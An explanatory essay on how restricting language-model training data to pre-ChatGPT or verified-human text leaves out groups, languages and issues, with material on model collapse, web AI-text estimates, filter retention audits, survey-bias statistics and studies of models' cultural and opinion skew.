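# Groups, languages and issues missing from pre-AI and verified-human training data

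## Why training data is restricted to old or verified-human text

A language model is a program that learns to predict text from a very large set of examples, called its training data. Most of that data comes from the public web, and until the end of 2022 people had written nearly all of it. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and chatbots from other firms followed. Since then, language models have generated all or part of a growing share of new web pages, so a developer who gathers text from today's web also gathers the output of earlier models. To avoid this, a developer can use only text from before late 2022, or use newer text only after some check that a person wrote it.

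Whether it is worth restricting training data to old or verified-human text depends on what the data is for. A model can learn long division as well from another model's worked examples as from a person's, if the examples are correct. The restriction matters more for value data, which is text, ratings and survey answers from which developers want an AI system to learn what people value. An opinion in such a dataset is evidence about people only if some person holds it.

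### How values get into a model

Training usually begins with web text. The model repeatedly predicts the next word of a passage, and training adjusts its internal numbers to make the actual next word more likely. The passages contain unlabelled moral and political judgements, such as which adjective follows a description of a man who left his family, or whether a strike is blamed on the owners or the workers. To predict such passages well, a model must reproduce these judgements, and it reproduces common ones more readily than rare ones.

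Human ratings come after the initial training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or correct the model's answers, and further training pushes the model towards the answers they preferred. Burden, Chiodo and colleagues, in *Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data*, call this a "layer of manners" on top of what the model has already learned. Paid workers do most of the rating, but the large providers also ask users to give a thumbs up or down or to choose the better of two replies, and millions of users can contribute far more than a paid workforce.

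Machine text can enter both the web pages a model trains on and the ratings people give its answers. A model gives a chatbot's web page the same weight as a page by a human author, so if one chatbot writes a thousand pages, its habits of judgement count a thousand times. The problem is harder to see in ratings. A hurried rater can ask a chatbot which answer is better, and a rater who only wanted help with wording may end up with a changed opinion. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, expect the later stages of training to escape contamination because they mostly use newly made data. That is true only to the extent that the people who make the new data work without AI.

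### Repeated training and the loss of rare views

Research on model collapse suggests that a new model trained on a chatbot's opinions may lose some of what earlier authors wrote, even though those opinions are a blend of that writing. Model collapse is what can go wrong when models train on the output of earlier models, round after round. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) made it widely known with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, published in *Nature*. According to *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024), they showed that the tail of the original data (its rare cases) disappears over the rounds.

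Burden and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with hats. If 1% of people wear red hats and 99% wear blue, the chance that twenty people picked at random all wear blue is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. A model trained on an all-blue sample might write only about blue hats. Its output then goes onto the web and dilutes references to red hats to, say, 0.5%, which raises the chance that the next sample of twenty misses them to about 90%. After enough rounds, references to red hats disappear, possibly without anyone noticing because each step is small.

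Twenty is a tiny sample. Llama 3, a model from the American company Meta, trained on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and a random sample that large is practically certain to include a view found on 1% of pages. A random sample of *n* pages misses a view found on a share *p* of pages with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a view on one page in a million, a sample of a million pages misses it about 37% of the time. The risk of missing a view by chance is therefore significant only for views that are already very rare in the data, which may or may not be rare among people.

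The loss is also hard to reverse. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a die that is rolled ten times without a 2 and then reweighted to match those rolls, after which a 2 can never come up again. Ten rolls of a fair die miss at least one face about 73% of the time. Another bias would remain even with unlimited data. Common methods of generating text favour likely wordings over unlikely ones, so, as *ForTIFAI* (2025) points out, a model that had captured its data perfectly would still produce too much of what was already common.

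Researchers dispute how much model collapse threatens real systems. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers on the subject and found eight different definitions, some of which conflict. They note that many of the prominent papers assume developers discard all earlier data after each round and train the next model only on synthetic text, which no sensible developer does. In one experiment they discuss, from a 2023 paper, Shumailov's team trained a small language model on Wikipedia text and then on its own successive outputs. The error on real text rose, fell back, and settled 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. This is a real decline, but less severe than the ruin newspapers had predicted.

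Schaeffer and colleagues do take seriously the form of collapse that matters for value data. They distinguish a model's average error over all real data from its error on the rare part, the tail. If the rare part is 1% of the text and the model's error is the same on all of it, doubling the error on the rare part raises the average by only about 1%, which a developer watching the average would barely notice. They add that the disappearance of rare data can harm marginalised groups most. The case for restricting value data therefore needs only the modest claim that machine text is poor evidence about uncommon views, even if catastrophic model collapse never happens. But deleting text can remove uncommon views too.

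### How much of the web is machine-written

In a 2026 study, Dolezal and colleagues ran text from new websites through Pangram v3, a commercial AI-text detector. By the first half of 2025, the detector classed up to about 35% of a month's new websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted, up from none before ChatGPT. The 35% includes text that a person wrote, dictated or directed with a model's help. The team sampled pages from the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's store of past web pages, aiming for 10,000 addresses for each month between August 2022 and May 2025, with at most one per host. They took the oldest stored copy of each page, kept its longest paragraph, and dropped any under 100 words or not in English.

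Dolezal and colleagues admit that detection is sometimes hopeless on very short texts and that its reliability may change. Their comparison of detectors used only 20 machine-written and 20 human samples for each band of text length. Pangram v3 also failed to spot text from two older OpenAI models of the kind available before ChatGPT. They think this unimportant because people reached those models mostly through programming interfaces, and they are probably right that the volume of such text was small. Still, the zero measured before ChatGPT is partly due to the detector's limits.

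For *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, an essay for the American research organisation Pew, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots dated January 2021 to July 2026. Common Crawl is a non-profit that archives the public web about once a month. The researchers scored each page from 0 to 1 with an open detector from Pangram and counted a score of 0.2 or more as a sign of AI writing. In the July 2026 snapshot, 10% of all pages scored at least 0.2. Among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release, 35% did.

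The gap between the two numbers is mostly due to age, since a snapshot of the web contains many old pages. The higher number, 35%, needs some care because only about 10% to 15% of pages carry a date that a program can read, according to Pew Research Center's description of its method, and those pages are not a random subset. For July 2026, the 35% is based on at most about 1,500 pages. Pages behind paywalls and logins are probably under-represented as well. The open detector also flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, which Pew attributes largely to false alarms. It agreed with Pangram's commercial detector on 96% of the 62,370 pages that the researchers ran through both.

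The two 35% figures do not independently confirm each other, because both rely on detectors from one company and a shared blind spot would affect both. They also measure different things. Dolezal's figure covers pages that first entered the archive in a given month, while Pew's pools everything dated from late 2022 to July 2026. The Next Web's *Pew says 10% of the web now shows signs of AI authorship* (2026) reports a third estimate, from the firm Graphite, that AI articles are approaching half of those newly published. The safest reading is that machines are involved in a third or more of new English pages. Neither Dolezal nor Pew gives a figure for other languages.

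Machine text is also spread unevenly across the web. In the first half of 2026 Pew found signs of it on about 9% of .com pages, 5% of .org pages and roughly 1% of .edu and .gov pages. A dataset built from the domains with the least machine text would therefore consist mainly of university and government pages, which are a poor guide to what the public thinks.

Dolezal and colleagues also found that pages the detector classed as AI-generated or AI-assisted were 33% more alike in meaning than other pages, and that their average score for positive sentiment was about twice as high (0.70 against 0.34). The similarity result is weaker than it sounds, because the measure picks up shared topics as well as shared opinions, and a lot of cheap commercial copy covers the same few topics. The sentiment result bears more directly on values, because a model that learns from cheerful pages will underestimate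 how often people complain.

### The comparison with pre-nuclear steel

Steelmaking uses large quantities of air, so after the first nuclear explosions in 1945, traces of radioactive material in the air ended up in new steel. Makers of sensitive radiation detectors therefore sought out older steel, often from scrapped or sunken ships. Soon after ChatGPT appeared, people began to compare text from before its release to this older steel. Lab News' *Lab Babble* compares the Internet Archive to the old ships.

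*The New Pre-Nuclear Steel* (2025) recounts how John Graham-Cumming, former chief technology officer of the internet company Cloudflare, explored the analogy between pre-AI text and pre-nuclear steel in tweets and blog posts. He also keeps an online catalogue of sources that predate the spread of AI-generated text. One entry is the Arctic Code Vault of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Jon Evans, on GitHub's blog, describes 188 reels of film in an Arctic mountain, which hold every active public code repository as of 2 February 2020, along with copies of Wikipedia and the programmers' forum Stack Overflow. The archive is a strong record of human work, but as data about human values it would represent people who write software and edit encyclopaedias.

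The analogy with low-background steel fails in two ways. Radioactive contamination faded after governments stopped testing bombs in the open air, and ordinary new steel now works for most instruments, but machine-written pages stay online and more arrive every day. More seriously, steel from 1930 works as well in a detector as clean steel made this year would, but a text from 2019 records what its author thought in 2019, so its age matters when it is used as data about people's values.

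### Three ways to keep machine text out

The simplest restriction is by date. A developer picks a cutoff date and excludes any later text. From here on, "pre-AI text" means text from before 30 November 2022. The method assumes that the dates are right, but Burden and colleagues warn that anyone can easily change a date stamp, and most web pages in Pew's sample had none. For an undated page, the developer has to use the date an archive first stored it, so a page that no archive stored before the cutoff is excluded. The method also assumes that little machine-generated text existed before the cutoff, which seems fair, and that people's views since then resemble their earlier views, which is a much larger assumption. Finally, somebody must still have the old text, and Burden and colleagues note that companies that ran e-mail, messaging or spell-checking services before 2022 hold vast private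 stores of it that newcomers cannot get.

Developers can include newer text by running each document through an AI detector and keeping those that score as human. Burden and colleagues call current detection methods "not very effective", while Dolezal and colleagues report that Pangram v3 made no errors on texts above 50 words in their tests, which covered five widely written languages. A developer who relies on a detector assumes that its mistakes are few and, just as important, that they do not fall mainly on particular kinds of writer. A developer who also discards AI-assisted text assumes that people who dictate their views to a chatbot have not expressed them.

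Proof of a person is the strictest of the three methods. The developer admits text only if its author passed an identity check or wrote it under supervision, or if cryptographic records show where it came from. Dolezal and colleagues suggest that this approach may become necessary for online discussion in general. The developer assumes that the people whose views are wanted are able and willing to supply such proof. An identity check also doesn't show that the person wrote the text, because someone with a real passport can paste in a chatbot's answer. Only supervision or a trustworthy record of the writing itself addresses this problem. Verified-human text is text that has passed a detector, an identity check or supervised collection.

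### Missing groups, languages and issues

Each restriction leaves out some people's views. To identify those people, a developer first has to name a target population, the people whose values the dataset is supposed to represent. A coverage gap is any group, language or issue in that population that the dataset barely covers or omits. The three kinds of gap can occur separately and need different fixes.

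People born in 2012 were ten years old when ChatGPT appeared, so pre-AI text contains almost nothing they wrote.

Speakers of a missing language may still appear in the data. A woman in Peru who speaks Quechua at home and posts in Spanish adds her opinions to a Spanish dataset, but that dataset has no examples of how people argue, praise or scold one another in Quechua.

An issue can be missing from training data even when every group and language is represented. Pew Research Center's *Weekly Roundup* reports that 73% of American adults under 30 now think AI will lead to fewer jobs, up from 61% two years earlier. Pre-AI text includes many people's worries about automation, but before November 2022 those people had not yet worked alongside a chatbot or lost work to one. Adding more old text, even from more people, would not capture what they came to think afterwards.

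## Deciding whose values the data should represent and measuring who is missing

A dataset of text by American adults has no missing groups if its developer wants a model to reflect American adults, but it leaves out about 97% of the target population if the developer wants to represent everyone alive. The usual candidates for the target population are the model's users, the adults of one country, everyone alive, and everyone the model affects.

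### Choosing a target population

The argument for representing users' values is that users chose the product, live with its answers and already supply many of the ratings. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) cites OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's idea of letting each user decide within "broad bounds set by society". But user data cannot settle where those bounds lie, because they often protect people who are not users. For example, a person who receives a threatening letter written with a chatbot's help may not be a user.

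Choosing a country's adults as the target population has a large practical advantage because governments have already counted them. A census gives the size of each group, and national surveys give answers to compare the data with. *AlignSurvey* (2025), a test of how well language models reproduce survey results, uses nationally representative data from the United States and China, and the models did worst on underrepresented groups. A country's adults can also object to a developer's choices through courts and elections. The drawback is that the model also answers people in other countries, whom the target population leaves out.

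If nationality gives nobody a stronger claim to shape a system that people use everywhere, the data should represent everyone alive. However, *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that the set of preferences people share shrinks quickly as the group grows, until only abstractions such as justice and welfare remain. This is a serious objection to giving a model one set of goals on behalf of humanity, but a weaker one to building a dataset that represents everyone, because a dataset can record disagreement.

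The last option is everyone the system affects. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) starts from this population and proposes asking a representative subset when asking everyone is impossible. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) also counts the public at large as stakeholders, and argues that the public should have a say in how developers collect and select data. This option's advantage is that it counts people who bear the consequences even if they don't use the product, such as a job applicant whom a screening tool rejects. But some of those affected cannot supply any data. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that others speak for small children and animals, and *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) raises the question of people not yet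 born.

Whether a dataset is representative depends on whose values it is meant to represent. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes a project in which more than 13,000 volunteers contributed data in 35 languages, about half of it in English, a fifth in German and a tenth in Spanish. That mix may be acceptable for a chatbot with mostly European and American users. But if the data is meant to represent everyone in the world, the German share is more than ten times too large, because fewer than 2% of people speak German.

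All four options assume that the public's values should guide the system. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) describes the alternative of leaving the question to ethics experts, which would not require a representative dataset. A representative dataset does not guarantee anyone influence. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) discusses an experiment in which Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, let members of the public help choose a model's principles. The majority's principles then governed the model's answers to everyone, including people who had rejected them.

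A usable target also needs a date and a list of issues. The date matters because what people want changes over time, as *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out. *Representative Social Choice* (2024) treats the data as a sample of person-issue pairs. On that view, a man who posts only about football is still missing from the data on euthanasia.

### Retention rates and their ratios

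Once the target is fixed, an auditor can measure how much of each group's text survives each filter. This share is the group's retention rate. If a filter keeps 720 of 1,000 pages by writers over 65 and 800 of 1,000 pages by younger writers, the retention rates are 72% and 80%, and the ratio of the first to the second is 0.9. A ratio of 1 means the filter keeps the same share of both groups' text.

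Comparing removal rates instead can exaggerate a disparity or hide one. A mild filter that removes 2% of one group's pages and 5% of another's is two and a half times as likely to reject a page from the second group, but the retention ratio is 0.97, so the groups' relative shares barely change. A harsh filter that removes 90% and 95% seems to treat the groups almost equally, but it leaves the second with half as much text per page collected as the first. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024), which ran ten common filters over pages from 10.3 million websites, therefore tested the filters that assign scores at two settings, one that drops only the lowest-scoring pages and one that keeps only the highest-scoring.

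Developers usually apply several filters in a row. Suppose older writers' pages pass three filters at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 times the rate of younger writers' pages. If the filters act independently within each group, so that passing one does not change a page's chance of passing the next, the combined ratio is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 0.65. An auditor who looked at each filter alone might approve all three, even though together they would remove about a third of older writers' text relative to younger writers' text.

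Filters often do not act independently. Suppose the three filters remove nothing by younger writers and, applied alone, would keep 90%, 80% and 90% of older writers' text. If the strictest filter rejects every page that the other two reject, 80% of the older writers' text survives. If no page fails more than one filter, the losses add up to 40% and only 60% survives. The true figure can lie anywhere between these two.

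There is some evidence that filters overlap in what they remove. Lucy and colleagues found that four language-identification programs ranked topics in much the same order, with an average correlation of 0.87. The topic ranking from a quality filter, which scores pages by how closely their wording resembles Wikipedia's, correlated almost as strongly with that of one of the programs. Two such filters probably reject many of the same pages, so multiplying their separate ratios would overstate the loss. Lucy and colleagues tested each filter alone and acknowledge that developers apply several together.

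Measuring each filter on the text that actually reaches it avoids this problem. Ratios measured this way multiply to the correct total even when the filters overlap. However, they do not show which filter is responsible, because a late filter may have a ratio of 1 just because an earlier one already removed the pages it would have rejected. To find out whether dropping a filter would help, an auditor has to rerun the whole sequence without it.

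Retention rates also cover only text that someone has collected, so people who never wrote online have no retention rate. Suppose a group makes up 20% of the target but wrote only 5% of the collected text. After filters with a combined ratio of 0.65, its share falls to about 3.3%. The filters widened the gap, but most of it existed before filtering.

### How far off the average will be

How much a missing group distorts the picture depends on whether its members think differently from everyone else. Let *e* be the share of the target that the dataset leaves out, *A* the average answer among the people it includes, and *B* the average among the people it leaves out. The true average for the target is (1 − *e*)*A* + *eB*. The dataset yields only *A*. Subtracting one from the other gives the coverage bias:

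*A* − [(1 − *e*)*A* + *eB*] = *e*(*A* − *B*)

A hypothetical dataset excludes 40% of the target population. Of the people it includes, 60% approve of a policy, and of those it excludes, 30% do. The dataset therefore gives an approval rate of 60%, but the true rate is 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 30% = 48%. The 12-point error equals the excluded share times the gap between the two groups (0.4 × 30 points), and it makes minority support look like majority support.

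The amount of text is not in the formula, so ten times as much writing by the same kinds of people would still give 60%. The error also differs from question to question. The same dataset may be accurate on whether parents should read to their children, where the excluded people agree with everyone else, and badly wrong on the policy. A bigger problem for the auditor is that *B* is usually unknown, even when *e* is known. If 40% of people are missing and nothing is known about their views, the true approval rate could be anything from 36%, if none of them approve, to 76%, if all of them do.

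### Reweighting and where it fails

Pollsters correct for an underrepresented group by giving its members more weight. Each member's weight is the group's share of the target divided by its share of the data. Suppose the 40% group in the invented case originally wrote 40% of the text, and its text has a retention ratio of 0.65. Its share of the data falls to about 30%, so each of its members counts about 1.32 times and each person outside the group about 0.86 times.

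This works if the remaining members think like those missing from the data, but often they do not. The members whose text passes every filter may be better educated or write more like the majority, and their opinions may also be closer to the majority's. The table shows the invented case under each possibility.

| What the developer averages | Approval |
|---|---|
| Everyone in the target | 48% |
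| Data with the group missing entirely | 60% |
| Group cut to 30% of the data, remaining members typical (30% approve) | 51% |
| The same data, reweighted | 48% |
| Group cut to 30% of the data, remaining members untypical (50% approve) | 57% |
| The same data, reweighted | 56% |

In the last row, the answer is still 8 points out even though the group has its correct share, so an auditor who checked only the shares would pass the dataset. A group that is missing entirely can't be reweighted, because the formula divides by its share of the data, which is zero. Analysts then tend to merge the empty group with its nearest neighbour, for example by letting 20-year-olds stand in for 14-year-olds, which assumes that the two groups agree when the data was supposed to show whether they do.

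In *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021), Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues compared three American surveys with the official count of first COVID-19 vaccinations. In the Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey, which drew about 75,000 responses a wave, people with no more than a high school education made up 14% of respondents but 39% of adults. Weighting raised their share to 39%, and the survey also weighted for race, but by May 2021 it still overestimated vaccination by 14 percentage points. The weights did not adjust for politics or rural residence, which Bradley and colleagues suspect account for part of the error.

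A survey by the news site Axios and the polling firm Ipsos had only about 1,000 respondents a wave but came much closer to the true vaccination rate than a far larger survey run through Facebook. Ipsos recruited its panel by post from a list of addresses and gave tablets to members without internet at home. In one wave, these offline members made up 21 respondents, about 1% of the sample, and leaving them out raised the estimated vaccination rate by half a percentage point. When Bradley and colleagues reweighted the Axios-Ipsos answers using only age and gender, the estimate was 2 points too high. The Facebook survey, which used much the same weights, was 11 points too high at the time, and the difference came mainly from whom each survey had reached.

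### Why a bigger dataset does not help

The Facebook survey collected about 250,000 answers a week and was the least accurate of the three. Bradley and colleagues calculated that its estimate of vaccination in April 2021 was no better than one from a simple random sample of ten people.

Xiao-Li Meng, a statistician at Harvard, had already worked out how this can happen. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed that the error of a sample average is always exactly the product of three quantities:

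error = *ρ* × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × *σ*

Here *f* is the share of the population in the data and *σ* measures how much people's answers vary. The problem comes from *ρ*, the correlation between a person's answer and whether that person is in the data. Random selection keeps *ρ* close to zero, and closer still in larger populations, but self-selection does not. The coverage-bias formula is the special case in which the data includes every covered person and nobody else, so *f* = 1 − *e*. In the invented case, *ρ* is 0.29.

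Even a very small correlation between whether people respond and what they would answer can make a huge sample no more accurate than a small random one. Meng imagined pooling the polls before the 2016 US presidential election until they held 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people. If the race is tied and 0.95% of Trump supporters respond, against 1.05% of everyone else, the correlation *ρ* is about −0.005. That is close to what Meng estimated from a large election survey after the results were known. A random sample of approximately *f*/(1 − *f*) divided by *ρ*² people, where *f* is the fraction of voters polled, would be equally accurate. Here that is about 400 people. The usual formula gives a margin of error of 0.06 points for the pooled polls, but the realistic margin is about 5 points.

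Later studies found the same pattern. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) compared two surveys of vaccination in India and found that the larger, with a median of about 25,000 respondents, was less accurate than the smaller, with about 2,700. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) applied Meng's method to a poll of the 2024 US presidential election and found that non-response still biased it.

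Size helps when a dataset covers most of its population. Meng estimates that records of 80% of American voters would probably be more accurate than a 1% random survey with a 60% response rate, but records of 50% might well not be. Few datasets about people's values come near even 50% of any broad population.

In their reply, *Big data, big problems* (2021), the operators of the Facebook survey agreed that large surveys do not solve every problem. But they argued that no single number can show whether a survey suits every purpose, and that theirs remained useful for deciding which places needed resources. They have a point, and Meng also defines data quality relative to a purpose. Data on values can be used to show which views people hold or how common each view is. A huge, skewed collection of web text can contain nearly every argument people make about euthanasia, which a random sample of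 400 could not, but it is poor evidence of how many people accept each one.

An auditor cannot calculate *ρ* from the data alone, because everyone in it was included. The auditor needs an outside figure, as Bradley and colleagues had with the vaccination count. For values, that usually means a good survey that asks some of the same questions. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) lists sampling bias, question wording and answers people give to look good as problems with surveys, and adds that survey results go out of date. Agreement on the questions a survey covers also doesn't prove agreement on others.

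### When the author's age, language or country is unknown

All these calculations require information about which group wrote which text, and most web pages do not give it. For each text, an audit should record the author's age, first language and country if the author or a platform's records supply them, and note the source of each entry. It should mark any missing detail as "unknown". It should record the language of the text separately, because that may not be the author's first language.

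An audit should treat texts with unknown authors as a separate group and report the share of them that each filter keeps. Whether to keep them is a separate decision. These texts also limit what the auditor can claim. If 3% of texts have an author who gives an age over 65, and 40% have an author of unknown age, people over 65 wrote between 3% and 43% of the texts. Publishing only the 3%, or excluding the unknowns and publishing 5%, would hide most of that uncertainty.

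Site owners' descriptions of themselves can reduce the share of websites whose origin is unknown. Lucy and colleagues used the sites' "about" pages to identify at least one country for 63% of websites, compared with 10% using web addresses such as those ending in .uk. But when they checked 200 of these pages by hand, only about 79% of the sites whose country could be identified were based in the country their page mentioned most. They chose not to study race or gender because few owners state either and the risk of mislabelling people was too high. The method also cannot classify people who never describe themselves.

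Guessing a writer's group from writing style is riskier. Wrong guesses mix the groups together, which makes a filter look fairer than it is. If a filter keeps 90% of one group's text and 50% of another's, the true ratio of the two rates is 0.56. If the groups are equal in size and 80% of guesses are right for each group, the measured rates are 82% and 58%, and the ratio rises to 0.71. Guesses also follow stereotypes. A program that treats slang as a sign of youth will misclassify a 70-year-old who uses it, so the "older writers" in the dataset will be the ones who write as the program expects. Giving older writers more weight then amplifies the views of that subset.

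Guessing authors' ages, origins or religions can also harm them, because a file of these guesses may expose people who chose to write anonymously. An auditor who does guess should record the guesses in a separate column, with the error rate for each group. Otherwise, anyone who later finds "67" in an "age" column will assume that the author supplied it.

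## Checking who wrote the English web before 2022

An auditor has to rely mostly on indirect evidence to find out who wrote the pages in a dataset of pre-2022 English web text. A page could enter the dataset only if its author had internet access, published something, and published it where the dataset's makers were looking. The auditor can check each of these conditions separately.

### From internet access to the crawl

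The UN telecommunications agency estimated that about 3.6 billion people, almost half the world's population, were offline in 2019, so they could not have posted anything that a crawler collected that year. By 2023 its estimate had fallen to about 2.6 billion. *Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) mistakenly gives the 2019 figure as the one for 2023. The paper adds that people outside Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies are less likely to be able to read and write, and that AI companies have more trouble getting hold of what they do write.

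Most people online publish little, and those who publish a lot are not typical of internet users. Surveys of Wikipedia's editors have repeatedly found that the great majority are men. Wikipedia's coverage is also uneven. In *Alignment Debt*, Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys (2025) summarise mapping studies in which North America and Western Europe account for a large share of articles tied to a place, while much of Africa barely appears.

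The dataset's makers then decide which pages to take. For GPT-2, a 2019 model, OpenAI collected pages linked by users of the discussion site Reddit and kept those whose links had earned at least three "karma", roughly the number of votes in favour minus votes against. Reddit's American users in those years were mostly men and mostly under 30. They had not written most of the linked pages, but their links and votes decided which ones were used to train GPT-2. An auditor of such a dataset has to check who chose the pages as well as who wrote them.

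In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) audited C4, the dataset Google used to train its T5 models. C4 consists of 365 million English documents from Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot, after filters that included a list of banned words. The team looked up the server locations of 175,000 randomly chosen pages and found that 51.3% were in the United States. India, Pakistan, Nigeria and the Philippines have the largest English-speaking populations after the United States, but India hosted only 3.4% as many of the pages as the United States did, and the other three countries each hosted 0.1% as many or fewer. The sample therefore had about 3,000 pages hosted in India and fewer than 30 in Nigeria.

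A server's location is a poor guide to where a site's writers are, as Dodge and colleagues warn. A newspaper in Lagos may rent space in a data centre in Virginia, and big sites keep copies around the world so that pages load quickly. The count therefore probably understates how much Nigerians wrote, by an unknown amount. Sites' "about" pages, which Lucy and colleagues used, give more direct evidence about the writers.

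The list of sites is more reliable, because every page has an address. C4's largest single source is Google's patent search, and another patent site is in the top ten. Wikipedia, the *New York Times*, the *Los Angeles Times*, Al Jazeera, scientific publishers and a stock-tipping site also rank high. Patents contain hardly any opinions, so C4 holds less data about people's values than a reader might expect from its 156 billion tokens. People who write for a living wrote much of the rest of the text from these large sites. More than a tenth of the patents came from offices that require filings in a language other than English, and Google had machine-translated many of them into English, so humans did not write all of the text even in a dataset from 2019.

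Dodge and colleagues also looked for the source of a model's prejudice. They asked a question-answering model 294,000 questions that made it choose between people of two ethnicities, such as which of two women was a bad driver. Its answers were among the most favourable to Jewish people and among the least favourable to Arabs. In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words in paragraphs containing "Jewish" were positive, against 65.7% for "Arab". The gap was 4.5 points in *New York Times* articles, and there was no gap in Al Jazeera articles. This does not prove that the text caused the model's answers, but a dataset with a larger share of Al Jazeera articles would have given the model different examples to learn from.

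### How closely models match American opinion

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) compared language models' answers to survey questions with those of the American public and 60 groups within it. They gave 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew's surveys of American adults to nine models from OpenAI and the Israeli company AI21 Labs. Both companies had trained these models before ChatGPT came out, so the study is close to a test of pre-AI text. For each question, the team recorded the probability that the model gave to each answer, which produced a distribution of opinion like a poll's.

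The match score runs from 0 to 1 and falls as the answers get further apart. If everyone in a group answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale that ends in "not at all", a model that always answers "a fair amount" is one step away out of a possible three, so it scores 0.67. A model that always answers "not at all" scores 0.

All 60 groups, even the least typical, resembled the public more closely than any of the nine models did. Most of the models matched the public about as well as Democrats match Republicans on climate change. The table gives the scores for some groups on two OpenAI models, one trained only on text and the other tuned on human feedback.

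| Group | davinci (text only) | text-davinci-003 (tuned) |
|---|---|---|
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |

Before tuning, the model's answers were slightly closer to those of poor Americans than to those of rich ones, which is odd if rich people wrote most of the web. One possible reason is that an untuned model spreads its probability over several answers, which may match groups whose members disagree a lot. After tuning, its answers were relatively closer to those of rich people and liberals, but they were further from every group in the table than before, and these shifts were larger than the gaps between groups. The tuned model often put more than 99% of its probability on one answer. On Joe Biden's performance as president, that answer was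 approval, which exaggerated Democrats' support for him.

All nine models, whatever their training, were a poor match for people over 65, widowed people, Mormons and people who often attend religious services. Santurkar and colleagues point out that almost none of the people who rated answers for InstructGPT, an earlier tuned model from OpenAI, were over 65. This can't be the whole explanation, because the untuned models also matched older people badly. Telling a model to answer as a member of a group improved the match a little but closed none of the gaps between groups.

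### How closely models match other countries

Atari and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT questions from the World Values Survey, collected 1,000 answers to each, and compared these with the answers of 94,278 people in 65 countries. On the 262 items they kept, GPT's answers were closest to those from the United States and Uruguay, followed by a cluster that included Canada, Britain, Australia and Germany. They were furthest from those of countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan.

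They then calculated, for each country, how strongly GPT's answers correlated with the national averages. For 49 countries they could compare this with a published measure of cultural distance from the United States. The correlation was −0.70, so cultural distance accounts for about half of the variation in how well GPT matched a country. The match also rose with national income (0.85) and with the share of people online (0.69). The weaker correlation with internet use may mean that the skew doesn't come only from who was online, but rich countries also tend to have more people online, and a few dozen countries are too few to separate the two effects.

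The skew extended beyond opinions to a task in which people choose which two of three things belong together, such as shampoo, hair and beard. People in WEIRD societies tend to pair things of the same kind (hair and beard), while people elsewhere more often pair things used together (hair and shampoo). GPT's choices were closest to those of Dutch, Finnish, Swedish and Irish people.

### Whether newer models have the same skew

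*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023) placed five OpenAI models on a map that positions countries by their answers to ten survey questions. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from a concern with survival to a concern with self-expression. All five models landed near English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the exercise with twelve models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers. Ten answered enough questions to be placed, all in the self-expressive half. Their average was only 0.39 map units from that of the earlier OpenAI models, so there is no sign that the skew has shrunk, although most of the twelve were small or dated from 2024.

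*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, by asking them for advice instead of survey answers. The ten dilemmas included an arranged marriage and a parent's wishes about a career, and the people asking came from ten countries. Two other language models scored the 840 replies from 1 (putting the group first) to 5 (putting the individual first). On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than World Values Survey answers from the same country. The gap was largest for Nigeria, at 1.85 points. For Japan, the advice was 0.43 points less individualist than the survey answers.

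The exact size of these gaps deserves little weight, because each one compares a score for advice with a rescaled answer to a different question, using views on divorce in place of views on arranged marriage. The two scoring models also agreed only moderately (correlation 0.58). The pattern across countries is more informative. It suggests that the advice varied much less between countries than people's opinions do.

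Gaps between groups of Americans look smaller in strong recent models. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* gives match scores for five models. People over 65 still had the lowest average of any age group, at 82.7 against 85.1 for those aged 18 to 29. The difference was only 0.4 points for Claude 3.5, but 6.8 for the small open model OLMo 2. Among education groups, Claude matched people who had not finished high school least well. These scores come from a different method than Santurkar's, so the two sets aren't directly comparable.

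Users notice the misfit too. Oyemike and colleagues surveyed 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria. Of the 385 whose answers they could classify, about 52% reported cultural or linguistic problems, such as replies that assumed Western customs. The survey had no American comparison group, and some Americans would no doubt report such problems too.

### Whether the skew comes from web text or from tuning

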